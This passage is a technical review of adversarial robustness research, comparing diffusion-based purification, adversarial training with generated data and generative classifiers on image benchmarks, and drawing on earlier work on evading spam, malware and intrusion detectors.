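How serious this is depends on what the purifier can output. If it could output only realistic images, the attacker could exploit only the classifier's mistakes on realistic images, which are much rarer. A purifier that reproduces its input too faithfully also reproduces the attack. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compared several purifiers in front of a classifier that detects eyeglasses in portraits. A variational autoencoder preserved clean images so well that accuracy on them was 99.4%, but accuracy under attack was 0%. With a purifier that used a different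 kind of generator, accuracy was 94.0% on clean images and 75.0% under attack. These figures come from the attack that treats the purifier as having a slope of 1, so the 75.0% may be much too high.

### Adding noise and removing it again

The same paper introduced DiffPure, which purifies with a diffusion model in two steps. It first mixes the attacked image with random noise:

xₜ = √α · x_attacked + √(1−α) · noise

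The diffusion model then removes the noise. The defender chooses how much noise to add. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure typically runs the first 100 of the 1,000 noising steps, which makes α about 0.9. On the model's scale from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding more noise makes clean and attacked images harder to tell apart, as measured by KL divergence. But DiffPure adds far too little noise to hide an attack completely. If an attack changes every colour value by the full 8/255, the clean and attacked versions are still about ten standard deviations apart in the direction of the attack after noising, because a consistent pattern across 3,072 values is detectable even when noise hides the change in each one. Reducing this gap to one standard deviation would take about half of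 the full noising process, which would leave the image with only 28% of its original contrast, under noise with a standard deviation of 0.96.

More noise removes more of the attack but also more of the picture. Fine detail is lost first, and eventually too little of the image remains for the denoiser to recover its content, so it produces something else. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, tested a fast version of DiffPure and found that increasing the noising steps from 100 to 150 raised robust accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9%. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that beyond 200 steps robust accuracy falls too.

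### One result under successive attacks

Computing an exact gradient for an attack on DiffPure means backpropagating through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate values takes more memory than most researchers have. *DiffAttack* (2023), which presents an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, attributes the failure of earlier attacks to this memory use, to vanishing or exploding gradients and to randomness. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation to recover the gradient. This method is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

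The table lists DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in successive evaluations, all with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The two classifiers are WideResNets with 28 and 70 layers.

| Evaluation | Gradient through the purifier | 28 layers | 70 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | treated as 1 | 81.4% | – |
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | adjoint method | 70.6% | 71.3% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | shortened denoising | 46.8% | 51.1% |
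| Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024 | exact | – | 45.8% |

Lee and Kim calculated gradients through a shorter denoising process that removes the same noise in fewer steps. These gradients are only approximate, but they made the attack much stronger. Under projected gradient descent averaged over random draws, the 28-layer network had a robust accuracy of 74.4% when the attack used the adjoint method and 46.8% when it used the shorter process. AutoAttack was weaker, leaving robust accuracy at 63.6% even with the better gradients. Li, Sun and colleagues suspect that randomness interferes with the way AutoAttack adjusts its step size.

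Li, Sun and colleagues obtained exact gradients by recomputing intermediate values instead of storing them. Their attack takes 200 steps, averages 20 random draws at each step and passes through 100 denoising steps for each draw, so it runs the diffusion model 400,000 times for one image.

They don't name the classifier used for the 45.8% figure. It probably belongs in the last column, because they compare it with the 71.3% and 51.1% results and use the 70-layer network in their main tests. If they used the smaller network, exact gradients lowered Lee and Kim's figure by only one point instead of five. Each evaluation used only 512 images, so the margin of error is about four points. The large fall in 2023 is therefore much better established than the small one in 2024.

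DiffPure did not get worse between 2022 and 2024. Each figure is only an upper bound on its accuracy under attack, so all of them are consistent with a true value of 45% or less. Doubling the number of attack steps or random draws did not lower the figure further, which suggests that this attack has reached its limit, though a different one might do better. DiffPure has still kept far more of its accuracy than PixelDefend did.

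Stronger attacks lowered the measured robust accuracy of the original form of adversarial training and of TRADES by about three points each, but lowered DiffPure's by more than 20. The first robust accuracy reported for a new purifier therefore deserves much more doubt than the first reported for a new adversarially trained classifier.

### Where the remaining robustness comes from

In the original paper, Nie and colleagues found that making the denoising deterministic lowered robust accuracy by about 31 points, from 70.6% to 39.9%. Under the stronger, exact attack of Li, Sun and colleagues, the same change lowered it by fewer than five points, from 45.8% to 41.2%. Most of the apparent benefit of random denoising therefore came from disrupting the weaker attack.

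Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tried to remove this effect altogether. They fixed the random draws in advance, so the attack could target the exact purifier that would later process the image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy was 71.9% under an ordinary attack, 59.3% under one that averaged over random draws, and 23.7% with the draws fixed. They cite another study that controlled randomness in a similar way and found robust accuracy of 16.8%.

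The 23.7% is not directly comparable with the figures in the table above, because the attacker knew the random draws in advance, whereas the usual white-box attacker knows only their distribution. If the defender makes fresh draws in secret, 45.8% is still the lowest relevant figure. Liu and Wei's averaged attack was weaker than Li, Sun and colleagues', so Liu and Wei's figures probably exaggerate how much protection randomness gives. As with deep Bayes, secret draws protect less well against an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly.

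Liu and Wei explain the effect of randomness geometrically. Around a correctly classified image, the directions that fool the classifier form a cap, a round patch on the sphere of all possible directions. A perturbation succeeds if it points close enough to the centre of the cap, but new random draws move the cap. The attack that averages over draws had a correlation of 0.17 with the best attack for the draws used, so it pushed the image only about 17% as far in the most harmful direction. In a test on 1,000 images without a purifier, accuracy fell abruptly as Liu and Wei turned a random perturbation towards the harmful direction, as the cap model predicts.

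In *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) deliberately increased randomness by replacing a growing share of the noise in each denoising step with fresh noise. Robust accuracy rose steadily with that share. They present this as a stronger defence, but given Liu and Wei's findings, at least part of the gain probably comes from making the attacker's search harder.

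The robustness that remains with fixed draws comes from compression, meaning that purification makes nearby inputs more alike. When Liu and Wei purified slightly perturbed copies of an image, the copies' average distance from their centre fell from 1.00 to 0.24. However, purification increased the average distance between an attacked image and its clean original from 1.08 to 3.64. The usual description of purification as restoring the clean image is therefore wrong, at least in terms of pixels.

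This gives a way to predict robust accuracy. At DiffPure's usual noise level, purification shrinks small random changes to 23% of their size, so a perturbation of 8/255 reaches the classifier as one of about 1.8/255. The defence should then be about as accurate under attacks of 8/255 as the bare classifier is under attacks of 1.8/255. Liu and Wei predicted a robust accuracy of 26% and measured 23.7%. For a version with deterministic denoising, they predicted 10.6% and measured 10.9%. For one that only denoises, without adding noise first, they predicted 40.9% but measured 34.9%. One likely reason for the overestimate is that an attacker can choose changes that shrink less than average.

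The critics' objection about the fragile classifier is therefore largely right. The purifier shrinks the attack, and the unchanged classifier determines whether the smaller attack still works. The different versions all fell on roughly the same curve, and the classifier determined its shape.

Suppose the data follows a bell curve with variance σ² in some direction, and the purifier moves an input a small step h towards higher likelihood. This multiplies any deviation in that direction by 1 − h/σ². With h = 0.01, a deviation shrinks by 1% where the variance is 1, but by 80% where it is 0.0125. Purification thus removes changes in directions where legitimate data hardly varies and leaves other changes almost intact. Liu and Wei found the same pattern in diffusion models. The purifier should therefore remove little of an attack that stays close to the data manifold.

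### Newer purifiers

Lee and Kim proposed purifying an image eight times in a row, with little noise at first and more towards the end. This raised the 70-layer network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.1% to 56.9% and barely changed its clean accuracy. But Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Keep It Real* that Lee and Kim tested their defence with the attack that had broken DiffPure, not with one designed specifically for it.

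ADBM, a purifier built by Li, Sun and colleagues, is an ordinary diffusion model trained further on attacked images to turn a noised attacked image into the clean original. Against attacks using exact gradients, its robust accuracy was 47.7%, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure with the same five denoising steps. The original DiffPure, with 100 steps, reached 45.8%, and the five-step version with more noise reached 49.0% but lost about four points of clean accuracy. ADBM therefore mostly improves the balance between speed, accuracy and robustness.

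Räber and colleagues tested image compression programs as purifiers. These programs discard detail and then reconstruct the picture, in some cases adding realistic texture to fill the gaps. With one such program on ImageNet, accuracy under attack at an L∞ budget of 4/255 was 34.5% at the most realistic setting and 16.3% at the least realistic. At 8/255, it was 21.2% and 8.6%. The programs are deterministic, so random draws cannot explain the difference. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism itself makes attacks harder, which supports modelling the data. However, their attacks used only ten steps by default, compared with 200 in the tests of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, so longer attacks might lower these figures considerably.

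Two 2026 papers on purifiers report new records. One, *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026), uses much more noise than DiffPure and corrects the image during denoising to keep its distance from the input between a lower and an upper limit. It reports 44.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, which it calls a record for both purification and adversarial training. But adversarial training had already reached 71.0% at this budget by 2024. The 44.2% was also measured with AutoAttack, which was much weaker than averaged projected gradient descent against earlier diffusion purifiers. The clearer advance is in speed, as the purifier takes about one second per image, compared with 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's.

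In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a network that reconstructs hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. They found that small perturbations badly disturb the relations this network finds between patches, and their purifier adjusts the image to undo the disturbance. They report the best results so far on four datasets. The purifier solves an optimisation problem for each image, as Defense-GAN did, so a high score is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack had reliable gradients through that process. An attacker might also look for perturbations that leave the relations between patches intact.

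### Comparison with adversarial training

Li, Sun and colleagues used exact gradients to attack purifiers and AutoAttack to attack adversarially trained networks, because AutoAttack is the stronger test for those networks. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for the most robust of the networks trained on L∞ attacks. The L1 budget limits the sum of all changes.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | L∞, 8/255 | L1, 12 | L2, 1 |
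|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, L∞ | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| DiffPure, five denoising steps | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

Adversarial training leads by 23 points against the kind of attack it was trained on but does far worse against the other two. DiffPure was not trained on any attacks, yet its accuracy is above 40% in every column. The same pattern appeared with diffusion classifiers and on a set of 100 ImageNet classes. On those classes, the better of two adversarially trained networks had 50.3% accuracy under L∞ attacks, compared with 25.2% for ADBM, but 3.9% under L1 attacks, compared with 58.6% for ADBM.

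Purification's advantage over adversarial training nearly disappears when the defender knows which norm the attacker will use. In Lee and Kim's tests at an L2 budget of 0.5, the best 70-layer network trained on L2 attacks had a robust accuracy of 82.3% under AutoAttack. DiffPure had 83.0% under averaged projected gradient descent, and Lee and Kim's own purifier had 83.8%. The attacks on the purifiers used approximate gradients, and exact gradients might well put adversarial training ahead.

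Purifiers also do well against attackers who can only send queries. In Li, Sun and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an attack at 8/255 that searches at random using the classifier's outputs left DiffPure with 90.5% accuracy and the best adversarially trained network with 76.3%. This matters because many real attackers cannot see the model's weights. But the purifier's random draws make the answers to such queries noisy, so an attack that repeats each query and averages the answers would be a fairer test.

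## Experiments that combine a data model with adversarial training

A defender can use both strategies together. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers are adversarially trained on millions of images generated by a model of the data. The theory of how many examples robust learning needs helps explain why this works.

### How much data robust learning needs

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that their adversarially trained network resisted attacks on practically all CIFAR-10 training images but on only 47% of test images. To find out whether a lack of data could cause such a gap, they analysed a simple distribution with two equally common classes, where each input consists of d numbers. Inputs of one class follow a bell curve around an unknown point θ, and inputs of the other follow one around −θ, both with standard deviation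 σ in every direction. The length of θ is √d.

If σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 1% error. For 1% error under L∞ attacks of size ε, the required number of examples n satisfies

c · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ · ε²√d

where c and c′ are constants. Averaging the examples, with the signs of one class reversed, achieves the upper limit. The lower limit holds for every learning method.

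A numerical case shows where the extra examples go. Let d = 10,000, σ = 10 and ε = 0.5, so the attack is tiny compared with the noise in each number. A linear classifier with weights w has a robust accuracy of

Φ( (θ·w − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Setting ε = 0 gives the clean accuracy. If w comes from one example, θ·w is about 10,000 and σ‖w‖₂ is about 10,050, which gives 84% clean accuracy. But ε‖w‖₁ is about 40,000, because the noise in the example has made every weight far too large, so robust accuracy is only 0.1%. The errors in the weights largely cancel out on ordinary inputs, while an attacker makes them add up. Averaging more examples shrinks them.

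| Labelled examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 17% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 79% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

A cleverer method than averaging has the same problem. After seeing the examples, the learner's best prediction for the next input is a bell curve around some point z for the first class and around −z for the second. If no coordinate of z exceeds ε in size, the attacker can shift both curves to zero, which makes the classes indistinguishable. In the numerical case, one example leaves the coordinates of z with a standard deviation of only 0.1, so all 10,000 are below 0.5 in size with a probability of 99.5%. If the coordinates of θ themselves come from a standard bell curve, every method then has an average robust error of at least 49.7%. This includes methods that model the density, since they learn from the same example. At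 this size the bound is almost uninformative once there are two examples, but the gap it guarantees grows with d.

The amount of data needed also depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second distribution, in which every input number is +1 or −1. One example is then enough even for robust classification, because rounding each number to +1 or −1 removes any change smaller than 1. Similarly, adding a thresholding layer let networks become robust on handwritten digits with far fewer training images, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

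### What unlabelled images contribute

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that most of the extra examples don't need labels. Their method, self-training, has two steps. An ordinary classifier learns from the labelled examples and labels the rest, and the final classifier learns from those guesses. Suppose n₀ labelled examples are enough for a moderately accurate classifier. In the same bell-curve model, a robust error of 0.1% then takes

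- 4n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀) labelled examples, or
- n₀ labelled examples and 288n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀) unlabelled ones.

With the numbers above and n₀ = 1, the formulas give 100 labelled or 7,200 unlabelled examples. The second figure is a very conservative estimate. When the learner averages examples labelled by a classifier that is 84% accurate, the wrong labels cancel some of the right ones, leaving 68% of the signal. About 220 unlabelled examples (100/0.68²) are therefore as useful as 100 labelled ones.

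The method also works on photographs. Carmon and colleagues selected 500,000 unlabelled images resembling those in CIFAR-10 from a much larger collection. The table gives results at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (TRADES), labelled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 62.5% |

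More legitimate data gives no robustness without adversarial training, but it adds seven points of robust accuracy when combined with it. In an experiment on images of house numbers, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, adding 531,000 unlabelled images to adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%. Using the true labels for those images raised it only to 86.4%. So the adversarially trained network mainly needed more information about p(x), the distribution of inputs, which advocates of modelling legitimate data consider so important. However, self-training, the method used with the unlabelled images, only uses samples from this distribution and never estimates its density.

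### Training on generated images

A generative model can supply such samples when no more real images are available. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained generators on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images alone and drew a million images from each. They labelled these images with an ordinary classifier, then trained a robust classifier on attacked versions of both the real and generated images. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 for the same network design, with the best mix of real and generated images for each generator. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

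| Source of the extra images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.4% |
| One bell curve per class | 117.6 | 55.4% |
| Variational autoencoder | 26.4 | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 58.2% |
| Diffusion model | 3.2 | 60.7% |

A better model of the data generally gives a more robust classifier, but the realism of the generated images isn't the only factor. StyleGAN2 has a slightly better FID than the diffusion model but improves robustness less. Gowal and colleagues found that StyleGAN2's images lie a little closer to the training images than to test images, which suggests some memorisation. Even the blurry images from the bell curves improved robustness by about one point.

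The generator was trained on only the 50,000 original images, so the generated images presumably help because its built-in assumptions about how images vary let it fill gaps between the originals in plausible ways. Gowal and colleagues prove that a classifier with unlimited capacity doesn't need a faithful generator, provided that the generator sometimes produces every kind of realistic image, that the labelling classifier is right about realistic images, and that the generator doesn't produce images that fool the labelling classifier. Real networks have limited capacity, so how closely the generated images follow the true distribution matters more. On ImageNet, which has many more real images, generated ones raised robust accuracy by only 0.9 points.

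In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) switched to a newer diffusion model and measured the effects of the quantity and quality of generated images separately. With the same network design and training length, robust accuracy rose with their number.

| Generated images | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
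| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Without generated images, the network becomes less robust on new images as training continues, because it fits the attacks on its 50,000 training images too closely. Adding half a million generated images prevents this. Beyond that, extra images help mainly when the network is larger or trains for longer. A larger network trained with 50 million generated images for five times as many rounds reached 70.7% accuracy under attack.

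Wang, Pang and colleagues varied image quality by running the diffusion model for different numbers of denoising steps. Training with a million poor images (FID 35.5) gave a robust accuracy of 57.8%, while a million good ones (FID 1.8) gave 63.4%. In this test, the poor images provided over a third of the gain that the good ones did. But an ordinary classifier had chosen the million images from five million candidates, keeping those it scored highest for each class, so some of the benefit may come from this selection.

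### Features from a diffusion model

Diffusion models also learn internal features that are useful for classification. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, tested whether these features are robust by themselves. They added noise to an image, passed it through a frozen diffusion model and trained only a small classifier on the resulting features, without adversarial examples. One version had 73% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56% under AutoAttack.

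The same version had only 39% accuracy under 20 steps of projected gradient descent, which should be a weaker test than AutoAttack. The random noise probably makes AutoAttack less effective. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) retested a similar version with an attack that averages over the noise, and found that robust accuracy fell from 46.0% to 17.3%. That is still better than an ordinary network, but far below adversarially trained networks. Yagoda and colleagues had presented their method as an alternative that takes little compute but does not match the best adversarially trained networks.

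Huang and colleagues used the features during adversarial training instead. A diffusion model processes a slightly noisy copy of the clean image, and the classifier is rewarded when its features for the attacked image resemble the diffusion model's. The diffusion model isn't needed after training, so the attacker faces no randomness. On ImageNet, they tested training with this reward, with four million synthetic images, with both and with neither, always using adversarial training at an L∞ budget of 4/255.

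| Network and attack | Neither | Features only | Synthetic images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, L∞ 4/255 | 49.4% | 51.8% | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| ViT-B/16, L∞ 4/255 | 51.6% | 53.0% | 54.9% | 55.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B, L2 2.0 | 40.0% | 44.7% | 43.5% | 47.6% |
| ViT-B/16, L2 2.0 | 53.3% | 55.4% | 50.8% | 55.8% |

Against L∞ attacks, synthetic images help about twice as much as features, and using both gives nearly the sum of the two gains. Against L2 attacks, which the networks had not trained on, the features help more, and synthetic images alone made one of the networks worse. This fits the prediction that knowledge of the data helps most against unforeseen attacks, though only two networks are weak evidence. On CIFAR-10, where the networks already had 20 million synthetic images, the features added only 0.6 to 1.3 points against L∞ attacks.

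One ablation suggests that the generative objective itself matters. Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify the same noisy images. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 64.1% with the diffusion model's features, 63.4% with no feature reward, and 62.6% with the classifier's features. Training collapsed with features from three other widely used image models. One of these had been trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, so not every way of modelling images works.

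### Density models trained on attacks

In all these experiments the final classifier is discriminative. Yin instead used attacks to train a generative classifier. It has a separate network for each CIFAR-10 class. The network for class k outputs a score dₖ(x), which a standard formula turns into a probability Dₖ(x) between 0 and 1. Training maximises

E_(x from class k) [ log Dₖ(x) ] + E_(x from other classes) [ min_(‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε) log(1 − Dₖ(x + δ)) ]

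The first term raises the score of clean images of the class. For the second term, an attacker changes images of other classes to maximise their scores, and training lowers those scores. If this works, the score is high only where images of class k lie, so Yin treats exp(dₖ(x)) as an unnormalised density. The classifier picks the class with the highest dₖ(x) + cₖ, where the constants cₖ compensate for the unknown normalisation.

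The baseline was an ordinary adversarially trained network of similar total size. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the generative classifier had 72.3% robust accuracy and the baseline 70.2%. The generative classifier's lead grew as attacks became larger, even though it was trained with a budget of 0.3 and the baseline with 0.5. The baseline was more accurate on clean images (90.8% compared with 88.1%) and under small attacks.

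This is one of the few direct comparisons of a generative and a discriminative classifier that were both trained on attacks. But it is a single comparison, and the generative classifier benefited from a data augmentation method chosen to improve its robustness. Yin also used the test set to decide when to stop training, and tested only with projected gradient descent. Both classifiers score far below the best adversarially trained networks, which reach about 85% at this budget when generated images are added to their training data.

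The 2020 audit by Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen defences, including an earlier version of the method called asymmetrical adversarial training. According to Yin, the audit showed that this version was much less robust than an ordinary adversarially trained network, despite being ten times larger. The original evaluation had attacked the combined loss. A better attack raises the score of each wrong class separately and keeps the most harmful result, and Yin used this attack on the new version. The new version also learns the constants cₖ, whereas the old one assumed equal normalisation for all classes. This change can't explain the improvement, because learning the constants changed clean accuracy by only 0.03 points.

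### Generative abilities of robust classifiers

Adversarial training also gives classifiers some ability to generate images. Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, started from a rough random image and followed the gradient that raises the classifier's score for a chosen class. This produces recognisable objects if the classifier was adversarially trained, but only meaningless noise if it was trained in the ordinary way. The same adversarially trained classifier could also fill in missing parts of pictures, turn one kind of object into another and sharpen blurry images, although it was trained only to classify.

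The reason is still unresolved. *MAGIC* (2022) describes two proposed explanations. Adversarial training may make the network learn high-level features from which the image can be recovered, or it may keep the network's gradients closer to the manifold of natural images. In either case, the network has learned only a little about p(x). In Yin's tests, images from the adversarially trained baseline had an FID of 61.8 and those from the generative classifier had 50.4, whereas good diffusion models score about 2.

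*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) approaches the connection from the other side. It trains a classifier so that the hidden density in its scores fits the data. The result is a joint energy-based model. *No MCMC for me* (2020) writes the objective with an adjustable weight α:

α · log p(y|x) + log p(x)

As α increases, the result shifts from mainly a model of the data to something close to an ordinary classifier. To raise log p(x), training increases the density at real images and reduces it at images to which the model wrongly assigns high density. It finds these images by taking about 20 small, noisy gradient steps towards higher density. Adversarial training uses a very similar loop, but its search must stay within ε of a real image.

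Joint models have drawbacks. In the comparison in *No MCMC for me*, the original joint model reached 92.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary classifier, and its training regularly diverged with the default settings. Its density is better than a flow model's at identifying images of house numbers as outside the training distribution, but its AUROC is still only 0.67. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) cites reports that joint training improves adversarial robustness, but almost all of them are based on images.

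### Two mechanisms or two ends of one

The argument that adversarial training and density modelling share a mechanism and differ only in degree rests on the size of the perturbations, ε. Yin notes that training with larger perturbations teaches a network to generate more realistic and varied images, but usually makes it worse at telling classes apart. With a small ε, training corrects the scores only near the data, which mainly positions the decision boundary. As ε grows, training has to correct the scores of more and more unrealistic inputs, until the network's scores indicate where the data lies.

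At its discriminative end, the weight α in the joint objective gives an ordinary classifier, which has no robustness, so α is not a second scale between adversarial training and density modelling. A better model of p(x) doesn't make the classifier robust by itself either, since self-training without attacks gave 0% robust accuracy. Something in training has to keep the classifier's answer constant around each input, and in these experiments the attacks do this.

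In the min-max objective, a model of the data improves the estimate of the average loss over legitimate inputs by supplying more of them, and the attack finds the worst case around each one. This explains why combining the two works much better than using either alone, and why better generators keep helping. For small perturbations, the two strategies are largely complementary.

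## Evidence from spam, malware and intrusion detection

Spammers and malware authors can make changes large enough to see. Engineers defending against them were choosing between the two strategies decades before deep learning. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the choice for intrusion detectors, which look for break-ins in a computer's records. Signature detection searches for patterns of known attacks. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for a user or a computer and treats anything unusual as suspect. Researchers were already proposing to combine the two in 1988.

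Wagner and Soto (2002) report in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* that slightly varying an attack is usually enough to evade a signature. A two-class classifier, trained on both legitimate and malicious examples, can generalise from known attacks, but attackers still look for what it has not learned. Biggio and Roli (2017) describe in *Wild Patterns* how spammers did this, first by misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones. In 2005 spammers began putting the message in an attached image, which text filters could not read. Filter makers responded with text recognition and signatures of known spam images, so spammers covered the images with random noise.

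This history supports the premise that attackers switch to kinds of input the defender has no data on. But a model of legitimate data can only detect attacks that look unusual in the features it covers. A model of the words in legitimate emails might not have stopped image spam either, because people also send each other photographs with little or no text.

### Enclosing the legitimate data

In spam and malware detection, only malicious inputs need a disguise. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015), in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, build their defence on this asymmetry. Let a(x) be an input after the attacker's changes, with a(x) = x for legitimate inputs. Attacks then increase the error of a classifier f by

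E[ ℓ(y, f(a(x))) − ℓ(y, f(x)) ]

where ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Legitimate inputs contribute nothing, so the increase comes entirely from malicious inputs that now get through. Ordinary training lets the classifier label regions without data either way. If the defender labels them malicious, the attacker has fewer places to hide, and there are few extra false alarms because legitimate inputs hardly ever occur there.

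A one-class detector automatically labels those regions malicious, but it does not use the malicious examples the defender already has. The one-and-a-half-class system therefore combines one-class and two-class models.

1. A two-class classifier scores the input.
2. A one-class model of legitimate data and a one-class model of malicious data each score how well the input fits.
3. A final one-class model, trained only on the scores of legitimate inputs, accepts the input if its three scores together look typical.

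Suppose a spammer adds so many innocent words that the two-class classifier gives the email a very legitimate score. The email may then fit neither the legitimate model nor the malicious one. Legitimate emails rarely produce that combination of scores, so the final model rejects it. The final model also takes only three scores as input, which makes it far easier to learn than a model of hundreds of features.

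Biggio and colleagues attacked each classifier separately, including the combined one. The attack searched for the input with the lowest malicious score within a set number of changes to the original. Because a word is either present or absent, the attack could not take small gradient steps. Instead, it tried changing the words with the largest gradients one at a time and kept the change that lowered the score most. In one version, the attacker knew everything about the classifier. In another, the attacker trained a substitute on a fifth as much data, labelled by querying the real classifier.

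The spam test used 5,000 emails, described by the presence or absence of 500 words. The malware test used 2,000 PDF files, described by how often each of 114 keywords occurred. The attacker could only add keywords to these files, because removing objects can corrupt a PDF. The score was the average detection rate at thresholds with a false alarm rate below 1%.

Without attacks, the combined system did about as well as the two-class classifier on spam and slightly worse on PDF files. The one-class detectors caught very little spam at low false alarm rates. Under attack, the two-class classifier's detection rate on spam fell sharply, whether or not the attacker had full knowledge, while the combined system's fell more slowly. The combined system also did clearly best on PDF files under attack, where even the one-class detectors beat the two-class classifier once the attacker had added enough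 keywords.

These results are good evidence that adding a model of legitimate data makes an ordinary classifier harder to evade, because the attacks targeted each system directly. However, the two-class classifier had not been trained on attacks, so the experiment did not compare the two strategies. The combined system's detection rate also kept falling as the attacker made more changes.

### How much harder evasion becomes

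*Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection* (Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi, 2019) measured the gain on another security task, detecting edited photographs. For each of three kinds of editing, an attacker with full knowledge tried to make 100 edited photographs pass as unedited. The table gives each system's AUROC without attacks and the mean squared change per pixel that a successful attack needed, with brightness measured from 0 to 255.

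| | Resizing | Median filtering | Contrast enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, two-class | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC, combined | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Change needed, two-class | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Change needed, combined | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Attacks aimed at the two-class classifier always fooled it and never fooled the combined system. Attacks aimed at the combined system also always succeeded, but they needed larger changes. The measure squares each change, so the L2 size of these attacks was only about 26% to 65% larger. Even the largest value in the table, 0.60, corresponds to a typical change of less than one brightness step, which is too small to see.

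Attacks fooled the combined system mainly through its two-class part. The one-class model of unedited photographs rejected 99% of the successful attacks on resized images, 80% of those on filtered images and 77% of those on contrast-enhanced images. A stricter rule that accepted an input only if this model accepted it would have stopped most of these attacks. It would also have caused more false alarms, and an attack designed for the stricter rule might have evaded it.

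Biggio and Roli describe several defences against "blind-spot" attacks, which exploit regions without training data. One is to reject inputs far from the training data. Another is to retrain on simulated attacks, which Dalvi and colleagues proposed for spam filters in 2004, long before adversarial training became common for deep networks. Biggio and Roli note that both defences tend to make the boundary enclose the known classes more tightly, which causes some additional errors on ordinary inputs.

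A defender can also make the boundary harder to cross without modelling legitimate data or generating attacks. Demontis, Melis and Biggio, in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), argue for designing the learning algorithm from the start to resist evasion. One way is to spread a linear classifier's weights evenly over many features. Suppose a malicious program scores 5 points above the threshold. Changing one feature with a weight of 5 may be enough to evade detection, but if no weight exceeds 0.5, the attacker must change at least ten yes-or-no features.

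### The case for detecting attacks

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, argue that detecting an attack is often more useful than classifying the attacked input correctly. A correct answer helps only if an honest person submitted the input and receives the answer, which isn't the case when the attacker submits an input he made himself. Detection also lets the defender respond. A self-driving car can pull over, a hospital can repeat a scan, and a system's operator can block the attacker's access.

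This distinction matters less for spam and malware. The attacker supplies the input, and correctly labelling it "spam" or "malware" already detects the attack. A robust two-class classifier therefore gives the defender the same opportunity to respond. The argument is stronger for tasks such as recognising road signs, where the correct label for an altered sign would not reveal the attack.

Miller and colleagues also argue that, with anomaly detection in place, a larger change to an input is more likely to fool the classifier but also more likely to be detected. When they tested their own detector on CIFAR-10 against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the share of attacks that both fooled the classifier and escaped detection peaked at about 13%, then fell as the changes grew. They consider it less plausible that an attacker would know the detector in addition to the classifier. That assumption is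 risky, because adaptive attacks have defeated many detectors that did well against attacks not designed to evade them.

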